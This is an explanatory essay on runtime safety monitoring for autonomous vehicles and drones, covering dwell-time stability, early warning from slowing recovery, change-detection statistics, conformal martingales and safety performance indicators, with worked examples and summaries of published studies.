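Suppose a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target state, can grow by a factor of up to *u* at each switch between controllers and then decays at rate *a*. Over a switch and the *t* seconds after it, the function changes by a factor of at most *ue*^(−*at*). This factor is below 1 if *t* is greater than ln(*u*)/*a*, which engineers call the dwell time. With *u* = 4 and *a* = 0.5 per second, the dwell time is 2.8 seconds. A system that always waits longer than this between switches is stable, as long as each switch happens inside the new controller's region of attraction.

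The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. For the two springs, *u* is about 9 and *a* is 0.2, so the condition requires a wait of 11 seconds. Waiting 5.5 seconds would be enough, because the value jumps up only when the firm controller takes over.

A timer that enforces the dwell time takes a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can check completely. The timer must not delay an emergency stop, so the simplest solution is to let the braking controller take over at any moment and keep control until the shuttle stands still. This switch can raise the value once, by a factor of at most *u*, but it cannot start a cycle.

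### What a bound rests on

A proof of recovery assumes a model, a list of conditions and a limit on disturbances. For the shuttle, the model might be the loop equation, and the conditions might be a speed of up to 25 km/h, a steering delay below 0.20 seconds and enough grip. The disturbance limit might be that gusts move the shuttle sideways at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The shuttle then stays within 10 centimetres of the centre, by the same calculation as for the shifting lane. A lasting gust that moves it sideways at 2 metres per second could push it out to 40 centimetres, where its cameras no longer see the lane markings.

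Critics can object that real failures tend to lie outside all three. In the San Francisco blackout, for example, a proof about each car's steering would have remained true all evening, because the trouble came from the number of cars that needed help at once. A search has the same weakness.

Engineers can monitor a stated premise, such as the 0.20-second limit on the steering delay. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) similarly recommend stating what an assurance argument does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in context.

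This answers the objection for every premise that somebody wrote down and can measure. It doesn't help with a condition that nobody listed, such as the half-second pause that defeated the J-turn, unless that condition also disturbs something the system measures.

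## Early warning from slowing recovery

A worn motor or a heavier load can make the shuttle take longer to settle after a bump. An engineer who tracks settling time might therefore notice, without knowing the cause, that the shuttle is approaching a threshold. Ecologists and climate scientists call this slower recovery near a threshold critical slowing down, and a group at Delft University of Technology has tested it on drones.

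### Why successive measurements become more alike

Engineers can measure a system's recovery rate without deliberately disturbing it, because gusts, bumps and sensor noise disturb it all the time. The slower the system recovers, the more of each disturbance remains at the next measurement, and the more similar successive values are.

The usual measure is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and the one before it. It is 0 for unrelated values and close to 1 for values that barely change from one to the next. For measurements taken at an interval *D*, *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020), a review that covers warnings of climate tipping points, gives this formula:

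autocorrelation = exp(−rate × *D*).

The size of the fluctuations grows too. According to *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025), their variance equals the variance of the noise divided by twice the recovery rate. For the equation with two valleys, sampled at *D* = 0.5, this gives:

| *r* | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance compared with *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
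| 0 | 2.00 | 0.37 | 1 |
| −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 2.3 times |
| −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 10.5 times |

If the interval *D* were 0.01, the three autocorrelations would be 0.980, 0.991 and 0.998, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

The formula describes a system that returns to its resting state without swinging. Some systems begin to oscillate at their threshold instead, as *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) explains in its overview of the theory, and the shuttle's weave is of this kind. For the loop equation with gain *k* and delay *T*, disturbed by steady random noise, the autocorrelation at any interval *D* up to *T* is

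cos(*kD*) − sin(*kD*) × cos(*kT*) / (1 + sin(*kT*)).

With a gain of 5 per second and a measurement every 0.1 seconds, the autocorrelation between successive measurements is 0.59 at a delay of 0.10 seconds, 0.74 at 0.20 and 0.86 at 0.30. At the threshold it is only 0.88, so an alarm set at 0.95, on the assumption that the autocorrelation approaches 1, would give no warning before the weave began.

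### Choosing the signal and the windows

Engineers have to choose which signal to watch, how to remove its slow trends and how much data to use for each estimate. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for all three.

They recommend watching the controller's output or the response of the motors it drives, because an unstable loop is likely to show up in the corrections. For the shuttle, the signal to watch could be the steering angle.

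The next step is to subtract a moving average of recent values. Otherwise a long bend in the road, which keeps the steering angle on one side for several seconds, would look like slow recovery. If *F*ₛ is the number of samples per second and *F*ₘ is the frequency above which the engineer wants to look for trouble, the average should cover at most

*F*ₛ / (4*F*ₘ) samples.

The window for estimating the autocorrelation should be at least eight times as long as the averaging window. At these limits, the averaging window covers a quarter of one cycle at the frequency *F*ₘ, and the autocorrelation window covers two cycles. Near its threshold, the shuttle takes about 1.2 seconds per swing, so the averaging window could be up to 0.3 seconds long and the autocorrelation window would need to be at least 2.4 seconds. If no frequency is obvious, van Beers and colleagues advise choosing the averaging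 window so that each remaining value is roughly a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise.

A short window responds quickly to change but gives a rough estimate of the autocorrelation. For *n* values with a true autocorrelation of *ρ*, the typical error is about √((1 − *ρ*²)/*n*). With 32 values and a *ρ* of 0.74, the error is 0.12, so engineers cannot detect a rise of 0.05 from a single window and have to combine many, which takes time.

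Subtracting the average also weakens slow swings, so an instability that develops slowly may be hard to see. Because it changes the autocorrelation, the values from the formulas no longer apply directly, and engineers have to measure what is normal for their own system.

### Drones with damaged propellers

In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real drones by cutting the tips off propellers. Their autonomous drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage to one propeller; its rotor speeds oscillated and it shot upwards. At 15% damage, it occasionally lost control in demanding flight.

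They then analysed 247 flights of about a minute each, 50 with intact propellers, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15%. The drone hovered, circled or flew between the corners of a box, sometimes in wind from a large fan. For each flight they calculated the median autocorrelation of each rotor's speed, which gave four readings per flight.

The readings rose with the damage. The probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reading from a damaged drone is higher than one from an intact drone, was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference.

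With 420 readings at 10% damage and 200 from intact drones, 0.59 is clear evidence that damage raises the autocorrelation on average. But it is a weak basis for judging one flight, because a damaged drone's reading is lower than an intact drone's 41% of the time. The typical rise was only 0.006, while the middle half of the intact readings spanned about 0.024.

If healthy and damaged readings follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm set at the level that 5% of healthy readings exceed would catch about 9% of readings at 10% damage and 26% at 15%. The damaged drone's readings varied more than this assumes, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

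The statistics pool all four rotors, although most of the rise came from the damaged one, so a monitor could do better by comparing each rotor with its own history. It could also average readings. Under the same bell-curve assumption, and if the readings are independent, an average of 50 readings at 10% damage would exceed its 5% alarm level about 74% of the time. The indicator therefore seems better suited to deciding when a drone needs an inspection than whether to abort the current flight.

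The study includes only flights that the drone completed, and all 247 ended without a crash. It therefore compares damaged drones with intact ones, not flights in which the drone lost control with flights in which it did not. The researchers calculated the indicator after the flights rather than on board.

How much damage a drone can tolerate depends on its controller. A second, human-piloted drone with different flight software could still hover at 55% damage, and its autocorrelation also rose as the damage increased.

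### A countdown to loss of control

*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) used the indicator to forecast the moment of failure. Its data cover four drones and 91 losses of control. In 83 cases, a deliberate spin of up to 2,000 degrees per second made the drone tumble because its motors responded too late to correct the growing swings. The other eight were uncontrolled climbs.

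The forecaster compares recent autocorrelations with values from healthy flight and values expected close to loss of control. It does this over three periods, such as the last 0.4, 1 and 1.5 seconds. As the drone approaches failure, values like those expected near loss of control fill the shortest period first. The forecaster treats detection over the longest period as the moment of failure, so a detection over 0.4 seconds suggests that about 1.1 seconds remain. If the detection over 1 second then comes sooner than expected, the forecaster reduces its estimate of the time left.

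It gave up to 0.9 seconds of warning, and an average of about 0.44 seconds on the smallest drone. On that drone, the researchers compared it with four neural networks from earlier work:

| Forecaster | Alarms before the spin began, in 49 flights that lost control | False alarms in 6 normal flights |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM network | 9 | 2 |
| LSTM network | 8 | 6 |
| CNN-LSTM network | 6 | 4 |
| GRU network | 32 | 2 |
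| Slowing recovery | 1 | 1 |

The networks gave longer warnings, but they often raised the alarm before anything was wrong. They also had to learn from flights that lost control, which the slowing-recovery forecaster doesn't need. On another drone, the researchers replaced the autocorrelation values measured near failure with a guessed range of 0.9 to 1. The forecaster still detected all 34 losses of control, only slightly later.

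It also detected all eight uncontrolled climbs on two other drones, using the original drone's settings except for shorter windows on one of the two. Its timing was less reliable on these drones, with an average forecast error of about 3.1 seconds on one and 0.7 on the other, compared with less than 0.2 seconds on the original.

Across all four drones, the forecaster raised false alarms in 5 of 31 normal flights. One of these followed strong oscillations in the rotor speeds, so that alarm may have been justified.

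None of the drones acted on a warning. The researchers consider 0.44 seconds enough for a correction because the smallest drone's controller updates 4,000 times per second. Heavier vehicles would need more time. The shuttle travels 3 metres in 0.44 seconds at full speed and needs 7 metres to stop.

### A pendulum close to falling

In a simulation, van Beers and colleagues could move a system towards its threshold in known steps. A controller balanced a pole on a moving cart while they strengthened the force that topples the pole. They ran 100 simulations at each strength:

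| Toppling force | Median autocorrelation | Average angle error (radians) | Runs in which the pole fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.74 | 0.0024 | 0% |
| 2 times | 0.79 | 0.0028 | 0% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.0103 | 0% |
| 3 times | – | 0.544 | 98% |

The indicator rose from 0.74 to 0.83 before the pole fell. When it reached 0.83, the angle error had already grown about fourfold, which an ordinary error check would have caught. The useful early warning is the rise to 0.79, when the error was still about normal.

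An engineer could not tell from a median of 0.79 alone how much margin was left. In another experiment, the researchers made the cart lighter, which forces the controller to react faster. When the cart's mass had fallen from 2 kilograms to 0.2, the median was again 0.79, but this time the pole fell in 1 of the 100 runs. At 0.1 kilograms, it fell in every run.

Even the healthy value changed, from 0.74 in the first experiment to 0.71 in the second, with the same cart, pole and controller. The only difference in set-up was that the cart started 10 centimetres from its target in the first experiment. That 0.03 change is a third of the whole rise before failure.

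The researchers also flew a real drone with shortened blades on one rotor. When that rotor had lost 14.6% of its thrust, the indicator was no higher than normal during hovering but rose during figure-of-eight flights, which the drone completed. At a 21.5% loss, the indicator was clearly higher even during hovering. Three of the five figure-of-eight flights at that level ended in a crash, and in the other two the drone repeatedly shot upwards. A hover test beforehand would therefore have revealed the more dangerous fault but not the milder one. There were only five flights in each condition.

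The Delft researchers acknowledge several limits of their method. It needs a healthy reference, and if the drone was already close to instability when engineers recorded that reference, the drone may lose control before the indicator has moved much. Engineers also can't tell from the indicator how close the drone is to the threshold or what caused the change. The method gives no warning of sudden faults, such as a collision or an abrupt motor failure, because the drone's recovery doesn't slow beforehand.

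### Learned controllers

All these experiments used conventional controllers, which engineers design with equations. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on a learned control policy. The closest work is *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), which uses measures of slowing recovery to decide when to rely on a learned model's predictions about a power grid. That model does not control anything.

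The method should work for some learned controllers. The theory requires a system that returns to a resting state after small disturbances, whether its controller was engineered or trained. If a neural network steers the shuttle and produces output that varies smoothly near the centre of the lane, a slower motor should delay the shuttle's recovery much as it does in the loop equation.

Other learned behaviour would probably give no such warning. A policy that compares the values of waiting and overtaking can switch between them after a tiny change in the input, even while the shuttle recovers from bumps as quickly as before. A detector that misses a pedestrian because the score falls below its cut-off has nothing to do with recovery either. In the simulated walkers with chaotic motion, small disturbances grow instead of dying away, so there is no ordinary recovery rate to track. Retraining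 may also change the normal autocorrelation, and engineers would then need a new healthy reference for each version.

Testing a learned steering controller for slowing recovery would not be hard, because the search for the weaving threshold already involves driving the shuttle at a series of steering delays. Engineers could record the steering angle on those drives and check whether its autocorrelation rises before the weave begins.

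### Transitions without a signal, and signals without a transition

Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, tested the common suggestion that the brain's recovery slows before a seizure. They used 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 people, which included 105 seizures. They compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, then repeated the comparison with randomly shuffled seizure times. Only about one in seven of the 1,647 recording sites showed a difference that held up against the shuffled times, and most of those pointed to faster recovery before a seizure.

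The indicators also rose and fell with the time of day, probably because of sleep. A shuttle's indicator could similarly vary with the number of passengers or the road surface, so engineers should compare readings from similar conditions.

Wilkat and colleagues suggest that seizures may not result from a slow approach to a threshold, and mention noise and rapid change as other possible mechanisms. Warning signals can also be missing in models of physical systems. In a model of cloud cover, *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) found no rise in autocorrelation before tipping, and variance rose for only one variable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the threshold.

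Variance can also cause false alarms, because growing noise raises it even if the recovery rate stays the same. On a rougher road, for example, the shuttle's position would vary more even with nothing wrong with its steering. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which raises an alarm only if the variance accelerates as expected near a threshold and a straight line fits clearly worse. The test produced few false alarms in simulations, but engineers can use it only if they know which condition is changing and can record it.

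Studying only the cases that ended badly can cause a subtler error. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) examined simulated systems that collapsed by chance, without approaching a threshold. Suppose several bumps in a row push the shuttle to the left until it starts to weave. Just before the weave, its position moves steadily in one direction, so the autocorrelation and the variance both rise, even though the steering motor is not worn. A researcher who collected only records that ended in weaving would find the signal in many of them and might wrongly conclude that it indicates a worn motor.

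This matters a great deal to someone who uses the indicator to estimate how much margin is left, and less to a forecaster that only has to predict an imminent loss of control, whatever the cause.

The choice of signal can also decide whether there is a warning at all. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of oscillators that begin to move in step, and watched only three to five of the oscillators. One signal, the variance of how closely the watched oscillators moved together, detected the transition in at most 5% of runs. Another, the variance of each oscillator's own timing, detected it in 35% to 100%, depending on which oscillators they watched. Choosing the best oscillators required observing the whole network close to the transition beforehand, which is rarely possible with a real system. They could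 not measure false alarms, because every simulation approached a transition.

An operator with many vehicles might compare them all at one moment instead of following each over time. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, tested six such signals on 35 networks. The signals' success rates ranged from 42% to 76%, and the best signal depended on the scenario. In one network, one signal rose when conditions approached the threshold from one side and mostly fell when they approached it from the other.

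### What a safety case can claim

Such a monitor can serve as a safety performance indicator for a limited claim. For the shuttle, the claim might be that its steering recovers from small disturbances about as quickly as it did in the track tests when it keeps its lane at 20 to 25 km/h. If the indicator rises clearly above its reference, the shuttle may have changed since the tests, and engineers have reason to inspect it before relying on the old results.

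The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. Suppose 10% of a company's drones have the milder propeller damage, and the monitor flags 9% of damaged drones and 5% of healthy ones. Among the drones without an alarm, 9.6% are still damaged, so an operator learns almost nothing about a propeller's condition from the absence of an alarm.

Alarms can also mislead when real failures are rare. Suppose a monitor detects every loss of control but also raises an alarm in 16% of normal flights, as the Delft forecaster did. If 1 flight in 1,000 loses control, only about 1 alarm in 160 is real. The response to an alarm therefore has to be safe to carry out often, such as slowing down or booking an inspection. An emergency stop in traffic could cause more harm than it prevents.

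The safety case also needs evidence that the monitor works, which engineers can produce by deliberately adding faults. For example, they could add a steering delay of 0.20 seconds, the limit below which the weave cannot persist, and drive the shuttle on a track. If the monitor raises an alarm in all of 59 independent drives, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. They would also need drives without a fault to measure the false alarm rate.

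Measuring steering delay directly is better than relying on the monitor, because engineers know the limit and can see how far away it is. The monitor is more useful for causes that nobody listed, but the 59 drives provide evidence only about delay. Engineers should therefore also test the monitor with faults that work differently, such as a loose steering joint or an unevenly loaded cabin, and leave some of these out when they choose the alarm level.

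## Detecting a change and checking assumptions in operation

Some transitions happen without warning, so operators also need to detect transitions that have already happened. Anyone on board can tell when the shuttle starts to weave. A loose steering joint is harder to notice because the shuttle still keeps its lane and any single sensor reading could also have come from a healthy vehicle, so operators can detect it only by combining many readings.

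### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the shuttle measures the gap between its commanded and its actual steering angle ten times a second. In a healthy shuttle the readings follow a bell curve, which we can rescale to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loose joint raises the average to 0.5. The cumulative-sum algorithm, which E. S. Page published in 1954, detects the change in these steps:

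1. Set a running total to zero.
2. For each new reading, divide its probability if the joint is loose by its probability if the joint is sound, and take the logarithm.
3. Add this score to the total.
4. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. If the total has reached the threshold, raise an alarm. Otherwise, return to step 2.

For the loose joint, the score of a reading *x* is 0.5*x* − 0.125. Six readings might give:

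| Reading | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| −0.8 | −0.525 | 0 (reset) |
| 1.1 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.600 |
| −0.2 | −0.225 | 0.375 |
| 1.4 | 0.575 | 0.950 |

The score averages −0.125 while the joint is sound and +0.125 once it is loose. Without the reset, the total would fall to about −4,500 after an hour of healthy driving, and would then take another hour after the joint came loose just to return to zero.

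Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, review the theory behind the algorithm. If the threshold is ln *γ*, at least *γ* readings pass on average between false alarms, and the average delay before a real change triggers the alarm is about

ln *γ* / *I*,

where *I* is the average score after the change, called the information per reading. With at most one false alarm per million readings, the threshold is 13.8. The delay is then 13.8 / 0.125, or about 110 readings, which take 11 seconds. If the readings are independent and engineers know both bell curves, no other method with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

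One false alarm per million readings means one every 28 hours of driving, so a fleet of 100 shuttles that each drive ten hours a day could have 36 a day. Limiting each shuttle to one a year raises the delay only from 11 to 15 seconds, because the delay grows with the logarithm of *γ*. The size of the change affects the delay much more. For a shift of *d* standard deviations, the information is *d*²/2, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as long.

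### Readings that resemble one another

Readings taken a tenth of a second apart are usually similar, so each one adds less evidence than the calculation assumes. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) shows how to handle such data. Suppose each reading equals 0.8 times the previous one plus independent noise. Subtracting 0.8 times the previous reading from each new one removes the correlation, but it also removes most of the shift to be detected.

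In the example, the shift falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after the first reading, but the standard deviation of the noise falls only from 1 to 0.6. The shift is a sixth of a standard deviation instead of half, so each reading provides a ninth as much information. The delay grows to about 1,000 readings, or 100 seconds. Measuring a hundred times a second would not help much, because the extra readings would be even more alike.

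If an engineer ignores the correlation and keeps the threshold at 13.8, a run of similar high readings can quickly push the total past it even when the joint is sound. By a rough estimate, this would cause several false alarms a minute.

Fan and colleagues compared detectors on three sets of measurements from telecommunications equipment, each with about 800,000 readings. They set the thresholds so that each detector would have a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million readings. The detector that ignored correlation in the readings needed a much higher threshold and reported 889, 813 and 1,340 changes in the three sets. The detector that modelled the correlation reported 4,030, 2,697 and 2,890. For changes that both found, the detector that ignored the correlation took an average of 29, 6 and 42 readings to detect them, compared with 2, 1 and 6 for the one that modelled it.

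Nobody knows how many changes the data contained, so a higher count doesn't prove that fewer were missed. Modelling the correlation also requires enough healthy data. In simulations with strong correlation and a short healthy record, the more sophisticated detector did worse than the simple one.

### A new regime that nobody has described

The algorithm also needs to know what the readings will look like after the change. If it is set up for a shift of 0.5 and the real shift is different, a standard approximation gives these delays for independent readings:

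| Real shift (standard deviations) | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 seconds |
| 0.5 | 11 seconds |
| 0.25 | 83 seconds |
| 0.1 | 3.5 hours |
| −0.5 | Practically never |

A larger shift than expected doesn't impair detection. If the shift is 0.25, the average score is zero, so the total drifts up and down until it reaches the threshold by chance. If the joint fails in a way that shifts the readings downwards, the total stays near zero indefinitely.

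Engineers can run one copy of the algorithm for upward shifts and another for downward ones. They can also average the probability in step 2 over a range of possible new regimes. Tartakovsky and colleagues report a proof that the detection delay of the averaged version approaches the theoretical minimum as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter. Engineers still have to describe the range, which is difficult for data such as camera images.

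### Betting that nothing has changed

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is compared with normal data and flags inputs whose score exceeds a cut-off, so it doesn't need a description of the new regime. One common score is the entropy of an image classifier's output, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many labels. At ten images per second, a cut-off that flags 5% of normal images would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a detector needs to combine evidence from many images.

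Conformal martingales do this by betting. For each new input, the monitor calculates the share of scores in a reference set that are no higher than the new score. If nothing has changed, this share, *p*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler who starts with one coin might multiply their wealth by 1 + (*p* − 0.5) each time, which gives 1.4 for a *p* of 0.9 and 0.7 for a *p* of 0.2. As long as nothing has changed, the factors average 1, and by a theorem the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 coins therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs. The cumulative-sum algorithm, by contrast, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

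The original method adds each new score to the reference set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that the new scores therefore begin to look normal after a change. Keeping the reference set fixed avoids this, but a fixed set describes normal data only approximately, so the method must deduct a small amount from the gambler's money on every bet to keep the guarantee.

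Both versions can also be slow when a change comes late. The gambler loses money during a long calm period and has to win it back, much like a running total without a reset. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the original method's delay can grow in proportion to the length of the calm period. If a new bet starts at every reading, the delay grows only with the logarithm of that length. In one simulation, their version detected the latest changes about 350 times faster.

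*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) combines new bets with a fixed reference set. The bets share the original coin, which preserves the 5% limit on false alarms. The method was tested on the entropy scores of an image classifier that received clean photographs and then heavily corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean photographs before the change, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method with a fixed reference set. With the same number of clean photographs, the new method detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the older methods detected none that quickly. False alarms stayed below 5% except with the original method, which reached 10% with the largest reference set.

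Even the best of these methods missed 18% of severe changes within the first 100 images. It may never detect small changes. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence in them, the average *p* has to move more than 0.043 away from 0.5 before the gambler can expect to profit. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves it by only 0.028, and detecting that would take about 2,300 reference scores. The bets also respond only to the average of *p*, so they can miss a change that makes scores more variable without raising or lowering them.

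The 5% limit assumes independent inputs. Liu and colleagues used separate photographs, but successive frames from the shuttle's camera show almost the same scene. In a long tunnel, for example, every frame could have a high score, and the monitor might report a change every time the shuttle drove through.

### Confidence in each design assumption

An unusual input is not necessarily dangerous. Carnival decorations may confuse the classifier without affecting the shuttle's ability to stop. The thesis *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* therefore combines out-of-distribution detection with an estimate of the current risk and demonstrates the approach on a small remote-controlled car and in a driving simulator.

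Engineers can also start from the safety argument and monitor the assumptions it relies on. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in the position paper *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. A proof that the vehicle is safe rests on six assumptions:

- the vehicle is in a state from which the proof holds
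- it moves as the model predicts
- its estimate of the distance to an obstacle is accurate enough
- its estimate of its position relative to the pipeline is accurate enough
- it overlooks no obstacles
- it reports no obstacles that do not exist

Not all of these matter at the same time. While the vehicle detects an obstacle, it is irrelevant whether it would have overlooked one. While it detects none, false reports and errors in the distance are irrelevant. Writing this down as a logical formula prevents alarms about assumptions that currently have no effect on safety. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two kinds of detection error, but the explanation next to it is clear.)

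In the full study, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler version with two assumptions. A neural network steered the simulated vehicle, which was safe if it stayed between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor kept many estimates of the vehicle's position and heading and reported the share from which the proof held. The other checked whether the last four observations were consistent with the model of the vehicle's motion. Multiplying the two results gave the confidence that both assumptions held.

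In 194 simulations, the vehicle headed towards the pipeline and had to turn sharply. In about a third of them, a stuck fin limited how fast the vehicle could turn. When either assumption was false, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions were closely tied to safety.

To measure how well the monitors predicted safety, the researchers used the probability that a safe moment receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. If the confidence values for safe and unsafe moments follow bell curves of equal width, we can convert this into the share of unsafe moments that an alarm would catch if it also went off in 5% of safe moments:

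| Monitor | Probability of ranking correctly | Unsafe moments caught |
|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 0.66 | 14% |
| State only | 0.80 | 32% |
| Product of both | 0.82 | 37% |
| Combination learned from joint data | 0.92 | 62% |

Multiplying the two results helped only a little. The learned combination did much better, but it needs records of both monitors and both assumptions from the same runs, so separate teams cannot build the monitors independently.

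Overconfidence is worse for safety than underconfidence. In the range where the product was most overconfident, it averaged 18 percentage points above the share of moments that turned out to be safe. Ruchkin and colleagues then tuned the monitors to be more cautious, which removed the overconfidence but raised the average error from 11 to 31 points. In a second test, with a car that had to gather speed to climb a hill, the same tuning barely reduced the overconfidence. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final judgment of safety.

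Multiplying the probabilities also treats the assumptions as failing independently, but Ruchkin and colleagues warn that the failures may share a cause. In their example, murky water could make the vehicle overlook obstacles, report false ones and misjudge distances at the same time. Suppose two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together. If safety needs both, the product is 81% but the true figure is 90%, so the estimate is too cautious. If either one is enough, as with two redundant sensors, a calculation that treats failures as independent gives 99%, which is too optimistic because the true figure is still 90%.

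### Indicators tied to claims

A safety performance indicator (SPI) ties a measurement to a particular claim in the safety case. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, requires developers to define SPIs, each with a threshold. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that crossing the threshold means the claim is false, but staying within it does not mean it is true. They distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as unexpected emergency stops, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

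Ratiu and colleagues also set out the argument that developers implicitly make when they use SPIs to keep a safety case valid. It has three branches:

- The SPIs cover the safety case well enough.
- The operator collects violations reliably and analyses them in time.
- The response is adequate, whether it is a lower speed, a smaller operating area, a software update or grounding the fleet.

Each branch can fail. In San Francisco, for instance, Waymo could have had an SPI for how quickly emergency dispatchers reach someone on its telephone line. The unsuccessful calls of June 2025 would have violated it six months before the blackout, but the warning would have helped only if the company had added capacity.

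Engineers can choose what to measure by working through the safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), of the University of York, propose a method for this in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. For every claim, piece of evidence and assumption, engineers ask what could happen in operation to undermine it. They then decide what to monitor, how to judge the result and what should trigger a review. Three of their examples concern a car's object detector:

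| What could undermine the safety case | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse than in tests | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Over 10% more misses per 1,000 miles than in tests |
| Conditions differ from those in tests | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
| Someone has changed the software | The version number | An unapproved version is running |

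The paper illustrates the method but does not test it in the field. Such tests matter because the first trigger can raise frequent false alarms. If the detector missed four pedestrians per 1,000 miles in tests, a count of five in the next 1,000 miles would exceed the trigger, yet chance would produce five or more misses 37% of the time even if the true rate had not changed. The cumulative-sum algorithm would avoid most of these false alarms but take longer to detect a real change. When set to allow one false alarm per million miles, it needs about 360,000 miles to detect a 10% rise and about 4,500 to detect a doubling. A few shuttles might take years to cover 360,000 miles, though a large fleet would do so quickly.

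Some assumed failure rates are too low to confirm in operation. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, propose a contract for each critical component, recording the failure rate assumed in the safety analysis and the highest rate the analysis can tolerate. If the observed rate is higher, the contract identifies the part of the safety case that engineers have to revisit. For the control system of a driverless factory vehicle, one of their contracts assumes 4 × 10⁻¹³ dangerous failures per hour and allows up to 3.4 × 10⁻¹². By the rule of three, confirming that limit would take almost a trillion hours without a failure. The contract can still be useful, because a single failure would be strong evidence that the assumption is wrong.

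### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Critics can object that engineers monitor only the assumptions they have thought of, while transitions often arise from ones they missed. Working through the safety case, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose, makes omissions less likely, but engineers still have to think of each challenge to it.

If the underwater vehicle leaves a region it was proved to stay inside, at least one of the proof's premises must have been false. The monitor for its movement doesn't need a list of causes, because a stuck fin, a strong current or a tangled rope would all make the vehicle move differently from the model. However, the proof covers only the hazards in its definition of safety.

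Out-of-distribution detectors don't need a list of causes either, but they respond only to changes that affect their scores. A shuttle that pulls out to overtake because the estimated values of two actions have switched order may be receiving ordinary images.

Ratiu and colleagues accept that there may be no sufficient set of SPIs and propose meta-SPIs, which measure how well the other indicators work. One is violated when an accident happens without a warning from any lower-level SPI, which shows that an indicator is missing. Another is violated when new reports arrive before staff have finished analysing earlier ones of the same kind. The first reveals a gap only after an accident, but it can prevent the next one if the operator adds the missing indicator across the fleet.

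### When one change disables both the system and its monitor

The second objection is that the change that makes a system fail may also disable its monitor. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the laser scanner detects a pedestrian that the camera has missed. With the miss rates from the earlier fog example, 1 in 10,000 for each sensor in clear air and 90% in fog, the monitor catches nearly all the camera's misses in clear air but only 10% in fog. Fog is present in 0.1% of encounters but accounts for 90% of the camera's misses, so the monitor catches only 19% overall. An engineer who tested it only in clear air would have expected it to catch over 99%.

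Monitors that use the learned component's own output have a similar weakness. If a classifier confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, the entropy of its output is low and the image looks normal. Retraining the component can also weaken a monitor, even if the monitor's own code has not changed.

The reporting channel can fail too, as Waymo's overloaded telephone line did during the blackout.

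Engineers can reduce this problem by measuring the cause with a sensor that works on a different principle. Wheel slip reveals ice even if the sun blinds the camera. They can also design a monitor so that its own failure triggers an alarm. On a fixed route, the shuttle could check whether its scanner still detects lamp posts at known positions. In thick fog the scanner would lose some of them, and the shuttle could slow down before it met a pedestrian. The operator can likewise treat missing data as a violation rather than a sign that all is well.

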